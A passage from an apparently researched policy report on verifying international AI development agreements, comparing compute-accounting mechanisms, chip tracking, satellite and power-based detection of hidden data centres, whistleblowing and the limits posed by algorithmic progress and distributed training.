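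Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He would instead put three small computer clusters in a sealed room at the operator's site. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each provide a cluster they trusted, and a result could leave only if all three clusters agreed. The data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

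A shared data centre would be easier to guard than a sealed room at every site, but operators would have to send their secrets to it. Cankaya leaves this choice open. Governments that fear espionage may prefer his sealed rooms despite the extra guards, because they could keep the sensitive data at home.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace both arrangements. They prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result while keeping the private inputs hidden, but they are still very slow to produce. Cankaya reports a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (fragments of words). At 40% utilization, the pass itself would take about half a second, so the proof took very roughly 2,000 times as long. That is too slow to prove all of a data centre's work. But proving 3,000 such passes would occupy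 one A100 for only 28 days, so occasional checks on small models may already be practical.

### Comparing the log with the site's capacity

Every segment in the log could be accurate and the operator could still have left out other work the chips did. The verifier therefore adds up the logged work and compares the total with what the chips could have done, about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP a month at 40% utilization.

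If the log adds up to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.4 × 10^24 is unexplained, enough for a forbidden run. But if the chips could reach only 35% utilization on this kind of work, almost nothing is missing, and if they could reach 45%, the gap is 2.7 × 10^24. At a site this large, a small error in the assumed utilization can hide a whole run or make it look as if one took place when it didn't.

Sensors can help narrow the uncertainty. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether declared work seems to run too slowly, or whether chips draw more power than that work should need. Owners could add such sensors to existing chips, but precise measurements might require one sensor per chip, which would mean millions worldwide. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

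A verifier can also run a memory challenge, filling a machine's spare memory with random data and then demanding pieces of it back before the machine could fetch them from elsewhere. If the pieces arrive in time, the memory has no room for an undeclared model. Software can classify computing work from its power use and network activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that one such system recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the data centres' operators were not trying to mislead it.

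### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Each operation uses energy, so a power meter reading should put an upper limit on how much work a chip could have done. But some operations use more energy than others. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures how much computation a cheater could hide because of this variation.

The first experiment measured the energy a single A100 used for one basic calculation, matrix multiplication, run in 60 ways that varied the number format, the data and where in memory the data sat. The energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of about 25. If the verifier could confirm that the declared work used one common 16-bit format, the range narrowed to a factor of two. The second experiment measured the chip's power while it did no declared work, which varied from 63 to 96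 watts. The third added varying amounts of extra work to ten-second periods and measured how much more energy each addition used.

They used these measurements to calculate the largest amount of hidden work that a meter could not rule out. They state it as a share of the most work the chip could do in the same time in the declared format. The share can exceed 1 because the chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.

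| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| Total energy use, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The above, plus a rerun of the declared work at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| The above, and any hidden work resembles two tested pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| The above, and the chip was in active use throughout | 0.059 |

The 1.16 is a cautious upper limit because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. To test what a cheat could achieve in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs on another A100. Both jobs in a pair used the same total energy, but one was honest and the other had hidden work added. The hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity, so the true limit for a verifier with only the first row's information lies between 0.41 and 1.16. A meter alone is therefore weak evidence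 against a hidden training run.

The lower figures depend on conditions that a verifier may be unable to meet. If the verifier doesn't know the chip's clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 1, and no method of observing the clock is ready for use. The 0.34 also assumes a small difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. The last two rows apply only if a cheat's work uses at least as much energy per operation as the two pieces of a language model tested.

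The study also does not show how well the method would work in a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues used one model of chip and the chip's own energy counter, whereas a treaty verifier would use an outside meter that also picks up cooling and power conversion. They did not work out a limit for many chips together. They also considered only total energy, and a verifier might learn more from how power changes over time or from a second kind of sensor.

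Even if the lowest figure held for all 10,000 H100s in the example, a cheat could hide up to 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Hiding 10^25 FLOP would take more than six months. Power measurements would therefore be much more useful under a high training limit, or at a small site, than under a strict limit at a large site.

### Chips that report on themselves

If a chip had the right security features, the verifier could find out what it had run from the chip itself. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential computing lets the chip run an agreed program on data that the machine's owner can't read, and then sign the result. Together, these features could produce a certificate showing which code and data were used to create a model.

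The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing to run safety tests in private, in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet cover jobs spread over many AI chips, which include every large training run.

These features also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology. Owners often can't repair a flaw in the silicon, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or made.

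A chip that securely counted its own operations would be a far better check on computing capacity than a power meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to be using it. An agreement that began sooner would have to rely on inspectors and add-on devices.

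### Would slower links stop secret training?

A simpler idea is to slow the links between a site's servers without restricting the work they do. Chips in a training run exchange large updates to the model, while users of a finished model mostly exchange text with it. Clymer estimates in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that a rack of servers needs only about 20 kilobytes of incoming data a second for ordinary text inference. If inspectors capped each rack at 100 kilobytes a second, a 10-gigabyte update would take 28 hours to send, and sending a thousand in sequence would take more than three years.

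Clymer objects that limiting communication may hardly slow reinforcement learning, because producing the attempts a model learns from needs as little communication as inference does. Only updating the weights, a smaller part of the work, needs a lot of communication. Researchers have also found ways to reduce the communication that other kinds of training need. He concludes that existing prototypes for limiting a site to inference would probably not stop a determined developer.

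He expects any one of three stricter measures to slow training substantially with current methods:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory, leaving little for secret work.
- The operator wipes the servers' memory every few minutes, so that an undeclared model does not have time to load over a slow link.
- Reruns leave less than 0.01% of the servers' output unexplained, so that very little secret data can get out.

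None of these targets is easy to meet. The power study's most favourable result leaves 5.9% of capacity unexplained, which narrowly misses the first target, so the verifier would also need other evidence. Wiping memory every few minutes looks impractical if Cankaya is right that wiping one group of servers takes tens of minutes. According to Clymer, prototypes for rerunning outputs leave about 1% unexplained, which is a hundred times too much. Cankaya's exact reruns could close that gap if they work for large models.

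Clymer had studied these measures for about a week and first called their feasibility an open question. After more discussion, he added that governments could probably develop them at short notice, especially memory checks and accurate reruns. He thinks the measures would give governments at least a year to prepare better chips, but much less if AI systems were already inventing new training methods quickly.

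Exact reruns look like the best answer to the objection because they do not depend on training and inference needing different amounts of communication. The declared model would be unlikely to reproduce an output that came from a secretly trained model.

### Asking the staff

Inspectors can also talk to the people who run the site. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false statements. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them, and could offer anonymity and rewards. To protect company secrets, inspectors would ask only agreed questions.

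States could begin interviews immediately. They should work best for detecting a large secret training run, because many engineers would have to know about it. If a few loyal people could do the work, interviews might reveal nothing, and a verifier shouldn't treat their silence as proof that no secret run took place.

### The mechanisms compared

The readiness ratings below are based on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* for the mechanisms it covers, and on the evidence above for the rest. Intrusiveness means how much the verifier would learn, beyond whether a party is complying, if the mechanism worked as designed.

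| Mechanism | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip register | Inspections work today; the register needs engineering | Medium: shows the site's size and layout | The declared chips are at the declared site |
| Location checks by timed reply | Near-term | Low | A chip is near its declared location |
| Committed logs | Hashing works today; proofs of training need research | Very low until the verifier opens a sample | The operator has not changed the record |
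| Network taps | Commercial taps exist; versions that rivals could trust are untested | Low if only hashes leave the site | The record matches the traffic on the tapped cable |
| Random reruns | Prototypes | High, unless done in a sealed or shared facility | The sampled work produced the declared results |
| Shared data centre or sealed room | Proposed, with years of work likely | Low | A model or run passed the agreed tests |
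| Zero-knowledge proofs | Possible for small samples; too slow for general use | Very low | A calculation gave the declared result |
| Power measurement | Works today for rough estimates | Medium: shows how busy the site is | Hidden work stayed below a limit, which is often a loose one |
| Memory challenges | Early experiments | Low | The tested memory has no room for an undeclared model |
| On-chip certificates and counters | Need years of research and replacement of chips | Low if secure | Which code and data the chips used, and how much work they did |
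| Interviews and whistleblowers | Work today, with uncertain results | Medium: staff may reveal other secrets | The staff questioned have reported no breach |

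## Searching for undeclared chips and data centres

Meters, reruns and sealed rooms are useful only at sites the verifier knows about. To find undeclared sites, the verifier can count the world's AI chips and trace any that are missing, or search for the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying mainly on counting chips. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make them, whereas a search for buildings would mostly turn up sites with no AI chips, because more than 80% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI.

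### Counting the world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten made a rough count with data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and smaller known companies and unknown owners hold about 3.4 million.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could have at most about that many chips, and only if one party had collected every missing one. The missing chips probably have many owners, so any hidden cluster is likely to be much smaller.

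The ceiling is still too high to be reassuring. If the million chips were H100s running at 40% utilization, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes, and 10^27 FLOP, the highest ban threshold in the proposals compared earlier, in 29 days.

Better counting would lower the upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, but it's hard to see how counting alone could rule out a dangerous cluster. A cluster of ten thousand chips would hold only 0.05% of the world total. That total is an estimate, and a 5% error would be a million chips, as many as are missing.

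A chip with a known owner may also be missing. Suppose sales records show that a company bought 500,000 chips, but it declares only 480,000. If the verifier asks about the other 20,000, the company may say it scrapped them after they broke. Without disposal records, the verifier can't tell whether this is true.

The owner's name also doesn't show where a chip is or who uses it. The large data centres that Epoch has identified hold only about 15% of the world's frontier chips, or three million. Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, reports that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on chips in South-East Asia. These arrangements are legal under current US law and nobody is hiding them. But a register of owners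 would list the chips Tencent rents as Japanese, so a useful register also has to record large customers.

### Old chips and new ones

New chips are much easier to track because they all pass through a few companies. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse to let chips go anywhere else, and a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production.

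Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work with today's technology, partly because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. They do not assess the legal and commercial obstacles, which may be larger than the technical ones.

Smuggling is the most obvious gap. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Diverting 1% of the higher figure would have given smugglers 20,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 10,000. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests comparing customs records with the known needs of declared sites to reveal sudden rises in a region's imports. It also points to Blue Lantern, a US programme in which officials check buyers of American defence equipment before and after delivery. Customs records would not help with chips made and used in the same country, which matters for China because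 it has its own chip industry.

Old chips are harder to trace because they were sold before anyone kept such records. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might still be able to locate many of them. If inspectors also tracked every new chip, a cheat could use only chips it had hidden before the agreement, and that stock would shrink as the chips wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to matter mainly when an agreement begins. Governments could make that search easier by starting to record chip sales now, before agreeing on any limit.

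### What a data centre looks like from outside

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, and uses building permits and company documents to confirm the details.

These signs are weaker at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the training times calculated earlier. Their ratings assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site.

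| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling and building | Satellite images | Electricity records | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very large industrial cooling plant | Work | Work | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 m² | Work | Partly work | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Fail | Partly work | 29 days |
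| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Fail | Fail | 289 days |

Satellites stop being a reliable way to find data centres somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, because smaller sites can use less distinctive cooling equipment. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts (MW). In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so a row of them beside a 2,000 m² building is suspicious. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on supermarkets and offices. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but photograph the same ordinary equipment, and a country can refuse them entry to its airspace.

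Electricity records are also better at revealing large sites than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 MW day and night, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that level, few enough that a verifier could plausibly check every one. The same source puts the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, but an ordinary business can use that much power too, so a small site would be one of millions of similar customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more sceptical about medium-sized sites. It calculates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and judges this too little to reveal a secret data centre. The verifier also has to get the records from the electricity company or through espionage.

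With 1,000 chips, a developer could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month (last column of the table) at a site that satellites would probably miss. The same site would need 79 years to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Only a site large enough for satellites to see could break that limit within a few years.

More efficient chips will also make sites harder to see. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that one large data centre in Nebraska has the capacity of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 MW for its computing equipment, or 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch expects this to fall to about 0.44 kilowatts by the third quarter of 2028 as Google adds newer chips. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 MW, well under the 10 MW above which satellite searches work reliably. A cheat would need new chips to hide a site this way, so tracking new chips also keeps satellite searches useful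 for longer.

### How good is the evidence for the 10 MW limit?

The figure rests largely on one test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres in images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to show where detection fails. A classifier that could recognise half of all small data centres would miss all four about 6% of the time. None of the missed sites was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit might be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they depend on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies with better images may be able to find smaller sites. The argument from cooling equipment gives the limit some independent support.

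Finding a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture, because an analyst first has to know where to look. Epoch usually starts from news reports, permits and existing databases. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch accepts that some sites are too obscure to find this way, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. These sites are in the United States, where permits and local news are easy to obtain, and a foreign analyst would have less to work with in a country that keeps such documents secret.

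Detection would be even harder if a state tried to hide a site. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective at finding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective at 10,000. They conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site in this range, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that they have not studied deliberate concealment enough and that their range is very uncertain.

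### People and paperwork

A secret project also needs people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The credits probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres or supplied the equipment.

A secret project is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that somebody reports it that year is 94% with 287 people, but 18% with 20. A government would choose people it trusted and keep them under watch, which would lower the 1%. As AI systems take over more of the research, a project will need fewer researchers, although it will still need managers and people to build and repair the site.

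Rewards could make reporting more likely. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million in a settlement for misusing customers' money, and three whistleblowers later received $83 million. An AI agreement would need another way to fund rewards, since a government caught cheating is unlikely to pay a fine. It would also have to protect people who can't easily leave the country they are accusing.

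Besides interviews and anonymous reporting, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests watching financial records for signs that somebody is renting chips or hiring staff for a secret project. More aggressively, agents could pretend to run such a project and see which researchers offer to join or which chip owners offer to sell. This might help a government police its own companies, but it would do little to reassure a foreign rival whose main worry is a project run by that government.

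Suppliers and banks can also provide evidence. Data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' sales records may show a large order that no declared site explains. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as American banks already report suspicious payments. A cheat can falsify documents or buy through a front company, but this involves more people, who may reveal the purchase.

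Much of this work would fall to national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from member states. A small country might rely on American agencies to watch China and Chinese agencies to watch the United States, because each has a strong interest in catching the other. But an agency may be unwilling to explain how it learned of a violation, and other governments may not believe it.

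Inspectors will eventually have to visit suspected sites. At first they need only establish whether a site contains AI chips, which is much simpler than working out what the chips have computed. Inspectors could also visit declared data centres during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check that nobody is adding hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to other methods, because inspectors need a reason to visit a particular building.

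### Combining several weak sources

Several sources together can have a good chance of revealing a hidden site even if each alone would probably miss it. Suppose satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers and supplier records each independently have a 30% chance per year of revealing a particular site. The chance that all four miss it in the first year is 0.7^4, or 24%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 76%. Over two years, the chance of finding it rises to 94%.

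The result depends heavily on the sources being independent. If one secrecy measure defeats two of them, the chance of finding the site in a year falls to 51%. If it defeats three, the chance is 30%, no better than with one source. Employing only a small, closely watched team could have this effect, because it would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and spying at once.

Secrecy can also create new risks for a cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that hiding a site from satellites may require unusual contractors, and that tampering with monitoring equipment requires specialists. Any of these people could reveal the project. A designer therefore can't simply multiply together the chances for each source. It would be better to have a team play the cheat and count how many sources each of its plans defeats.

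Detection may also take too long. A 76% chance of detection over a year, spread evenly, is about 11% in any one month. If a period in the bargaining example lasts a month, this is less than the 15% that the slower builder required. A monthly chance of 11% is also little help against a run that finishes in three days. The verifier's best opportunity may therefore come earlier, while the party is collecting chips and building the site, which can take months or years.

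### Most suspected sites would be innocent

Suppose a verifier screens 1,000 sites, two of which contain hidden clusters. The screen correctly flags 95% of hidden clusters and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average, the numbers are:

- hidden clusters flagged: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9
- innocent sites flagged: 0.05 × 998 = 49.9

The screen flags about 52 sites, and only about one in 27 of them contains a hidden cluster. Even with 95% accuracy, nearly all the alarms are false because innocent sites are so much more common than hidden clusters. The screen would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to flag as many hidden clusters as innocent sites.

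If a second screen were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the 52 flagged sites to about four, of which nearly two would be real. But it could also miss a cluster that the first screen caught, so the probability that both clusters are still on the list would fall from 90% to 81%.

A flag should therefore lead to a further check, not an accusation. Even so, a government that fears spying may be reluctant to accept 52 visits, nearly all to innocent sites. In the test-ban talks described earlier, the two sides could not agree on even seven inspections a year. If looking for smaller clusters meant screening 30,000 data centres, the same false-alarm rate would lead to about 1,500 innocent sites being flagged.

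### Data centres under water

Some writers have suggested that a state might hide a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines this for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds that a wealthy state could probably build one, but only at great cost and with long delays. Construction and maintenance would be most likely to expose it.

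Building the cluster would require heavy sealed vessels and undersea power cables. Making the vessels takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which about 14 to 17 countries can build, and the shipyards are large, well known and visible to satellites. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay suitable power cables. Commercial ships like these carry transponders that broadcast their position, so a verifier could track them and investigate any that stopped broadcasting.

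Maintenance would be a problem because large training runs break down often. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one roughly every half hour. Many faults need somebody to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. The operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships to the site, and satellites could probably see the ships.

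These conclusions rest on engineering estimates, because nobody has tried to find a hidden cluster of this kind. Monitoring shipyards and cable ships would not detect a cluster that a state had finished before the agreement began. Teague and colleagues consider secret sites on land more likely, mainly because they are easier to build and repair. Their findings suggest that a verifier should monitor a few dozen ships and shipyards but spend most of its effort on land.

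### Would a serious secret project be caught?

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes tracking chips central to verification. In response to the objection that countries would sign and then continue in secret, MIRI says it expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones. It accepts that inspectors would miss some, but doubts that these would be enough for a serious attempt at superintelligence.

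MIRI also argues that inspectors could keep track of the people who develop advanced AI, because there are few of them. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to progress. It adds that governments that truly feared extinction would pay for better searches, accept intrusive inspections and punish cheats severely. MIRI concedes that the task would become harder if AI systems could do the research themselves.

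This optimism is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's finding that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. A search that is likely to find such a site can still have a real chance of missing it, as the 76% example shows. The two sides also don't differ much about how many chips could stay hidden. One member of MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, which includes Koopmanschap and Barten's whole range.

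The 10,000 H100s at the lower end of MIRI's guess would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while the 500,000 at the upper end would need 58 days. Inspectors might therefore have years to find a hidden project, or it might finish before they had agreed where to search. Either number of chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP within three days. MIRI's confidence must therefore rest on the view that superintelligence needs far more compute than the treaty allows, or that inspectors would find the people or the chips before the run began. Falling compute needs and training spread over several sites, which the next section examines, would weaken the first view.

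The second is plausible for a large project that starts after inspections have begun, because it would have to obtain chips, recruit experts and build a site while several agencies were looking for it. It is much less convincing for a state that set aside chips and a site before signing and needs only a small, loyal team. No public test has measured how often a search would find a project like that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled secret projects as part of its plan for an AI agreement. In *Additional research for Plan A*, it reports that many of its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

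## Judging when development could go ahead unseen

The searches described so far target chips and buildings, but a party may reach a forbidden capability without hiding many of either. To judge a draft agreement, a designer can list every route to the capability and ask what an outsider would notice on each, and how soon. Verification fails for that capability if a party could complete even one route before anyone noticed, as it did for well over a decade under the Biological Weapons Convention.

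### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons for delivering them. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. It provided for no inspectors, but a state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

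The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons work after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially did civilian biotechnology. Some of the work really was civilian, which made the cover story more convincing. American satellites could photograph the plants, but the photographs could not show what the plants were for.

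The first strong public sign was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, American agencies blamed a leak from a military laboratory, and outside experts disagreed for more than ten years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and colleagues went to the city and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, and concluded that the spores had escaped from there.

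By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had revealed the programme. He defected to Britain in October 1989, fourteen and a half years after the treaty took effect. American and British officials pressed Moscow in private and visited several sites in 1991, where their hosts denied everything. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin banned the work by decree. In a joint statement that September, Russia, the United States and Britain recorded that Russia had ended offensive research and halved the staff of its military biological programmes. Outsiders could not confirm this because they never inspected the main military laboratories.

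The Soviet programme shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. If each person who knew of a project had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the illustrative rate used earlier, 10,000 informed staff would produce about 100 reports a year. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but the first senior insider took more than a decade to come forward. Many of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and almost none could leave the country. A state that controls its citizens this closely could probably keep an AI project secret for longer than the 1% rate implies.

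A large AI training site is easier to recognise than a weapons plant disguised as a vaccine factory. But a party to an AI agreement could take several routes that don't need a large site at the time of the breach:

- It could use better methods to train the forbidden model on fewer chips.
- It could spread the training over many small sites.
- It could copy a model that somebody has already trained.
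- It could do the research that makes the first two routes easier, using people or AI systems.

### Better methods and smaller clusters

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability, shrinks the cluster that a verifier has to find. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the length of the training run stays the same, the time until a smaller cluster is enough is

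years = ln(old cluster size ÷ new cluster size) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to a capability that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today.

| Cluster that would be enough | At 3× a year | At 6× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 | 8.0 years | 4.9 years | 2.1 years |

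In one to four years, a project that satellites could find today would become too small for them to detect reliably. On the fastest estimate, it would fit within the draft treaty's limit for unregistered clusters in just over two years.

Progress also makes the training limit less effective. If a dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP today, a developer could train an equally capable one with 10^24 FLOP after 6.3 years at the slow rate or 1.7 years at the fast one. The developer could then train the model openly at a declared site without breaking the rule. Barnett expects that, if progress continues, compute limits will eventually become unenforceable, for example once somebody could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

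How seriously to take this depends on the yearly factor, which nobody knows well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made one of the more careful attempts to measure it. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and placed all the models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods behind it. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average from comparisons of different-sized models that Meta trained with the same methods. At the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

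The result is sensitive to k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across Meta's three Llama model families. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the higher value implies a factor of 4.5 and the lower one a factor of 12. After including the statistical uncertainty in b, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50. They have the least confidence in the family that produced the highest estimates, but found no good reason to leave it out. They also lacked the data to test whether methods improve faster for large training runs than for small ones.

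A factor of 1 would mean no progress, and a threshold set today would work indefinitely. That possibility is a fair reply to the claim that compute limits must soon fail, but it's a poor basis for a treaty because the same data are consistent with a factor of 50. The estimates also concern scores on general tests, many of them in mathematics and reasoning. The compute needed for a particular dangerous capability, such as designing a pathogen, could fall faster or more slowly.

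Drafters can allow for the uncertainty by stating how long the limits should last before a review. With a factor of 6, a threshold's tenfold safety margin would be gone in about 15 months. The thirty-day emergency changes in MIRI's draft treaty would be fast enough, but an ordinary treaty amendment, which each country's legislature has to approve, might not be.

### Training spread over many small sites

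Distributed training avoids the constant exchange of results that normally requires a run's chips to be close together. Many separate sites, called nodes, each train on a different part of the data and only occasionally combine their changes to the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) across several continents. The nodes in one run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised once every 38 minutes.

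Ordinary internet connections can handle this. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, and sending that much every 38 minutes requires about 70 megabits a second. The draft treaty limits links between unregistered sites to 25 gigabits a second, about 350 times that rate.

The treaty also forbids linking chips over a slower network to do one job, but a verifier would struggle to enforce this. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original draft left a loophole. A cheat could secretly spread thousands of chips across nodes that were each too small to require registration. If inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

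MIRI closed part of the gap with the memory limit mentioned earlier. A group of chips now needs to be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the old rule, a cheater could have put about 50 of the larger version of Nvidia's A100, an older chip with as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed, in an unregistered node. Now the node can hold only 16. This matters because training a large model needs several times as much memory as running it, and a node that can't hold the whole model has to exchange data with other nodes much more often.

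MIRI estimates that the new rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces a cheater to use five times as many nodes. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. It could be too high or too low, particularly if somebody finds a way to make nodes communicate even less.

MIRI concludes that a cheater would be very unlikely to keep such a network secret. The network would need tens of thousands of nodes, and technicians would have to set up and maintain every one. Any technician might report it, and inspecting one node might turn up evidence that leads to the others.

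This is convincing for a network of that size. Suppose each node has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being exposed. With 20,000 nodes, about 20 would be exposed in a year. But a cheat who only wanted to exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would need far fewer. As calculated earlier, 100 groups of 16 chips could do it in 18 days at full efficiency, or in 72 days if slow links cut their speed by three-quarters. At the same exposure rate, the chance that even one of 100 nodes would be exposed within a year is about 10%.

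MIRI's reply addresses the risk of a secret frontier model, but not of every breach of MIRI's limit. That may be acceptable for now, because the limit is well below the level most people consider dangerous. It becomes less acceptable as better methods increase what a developer can do with 10^24 FLOP.

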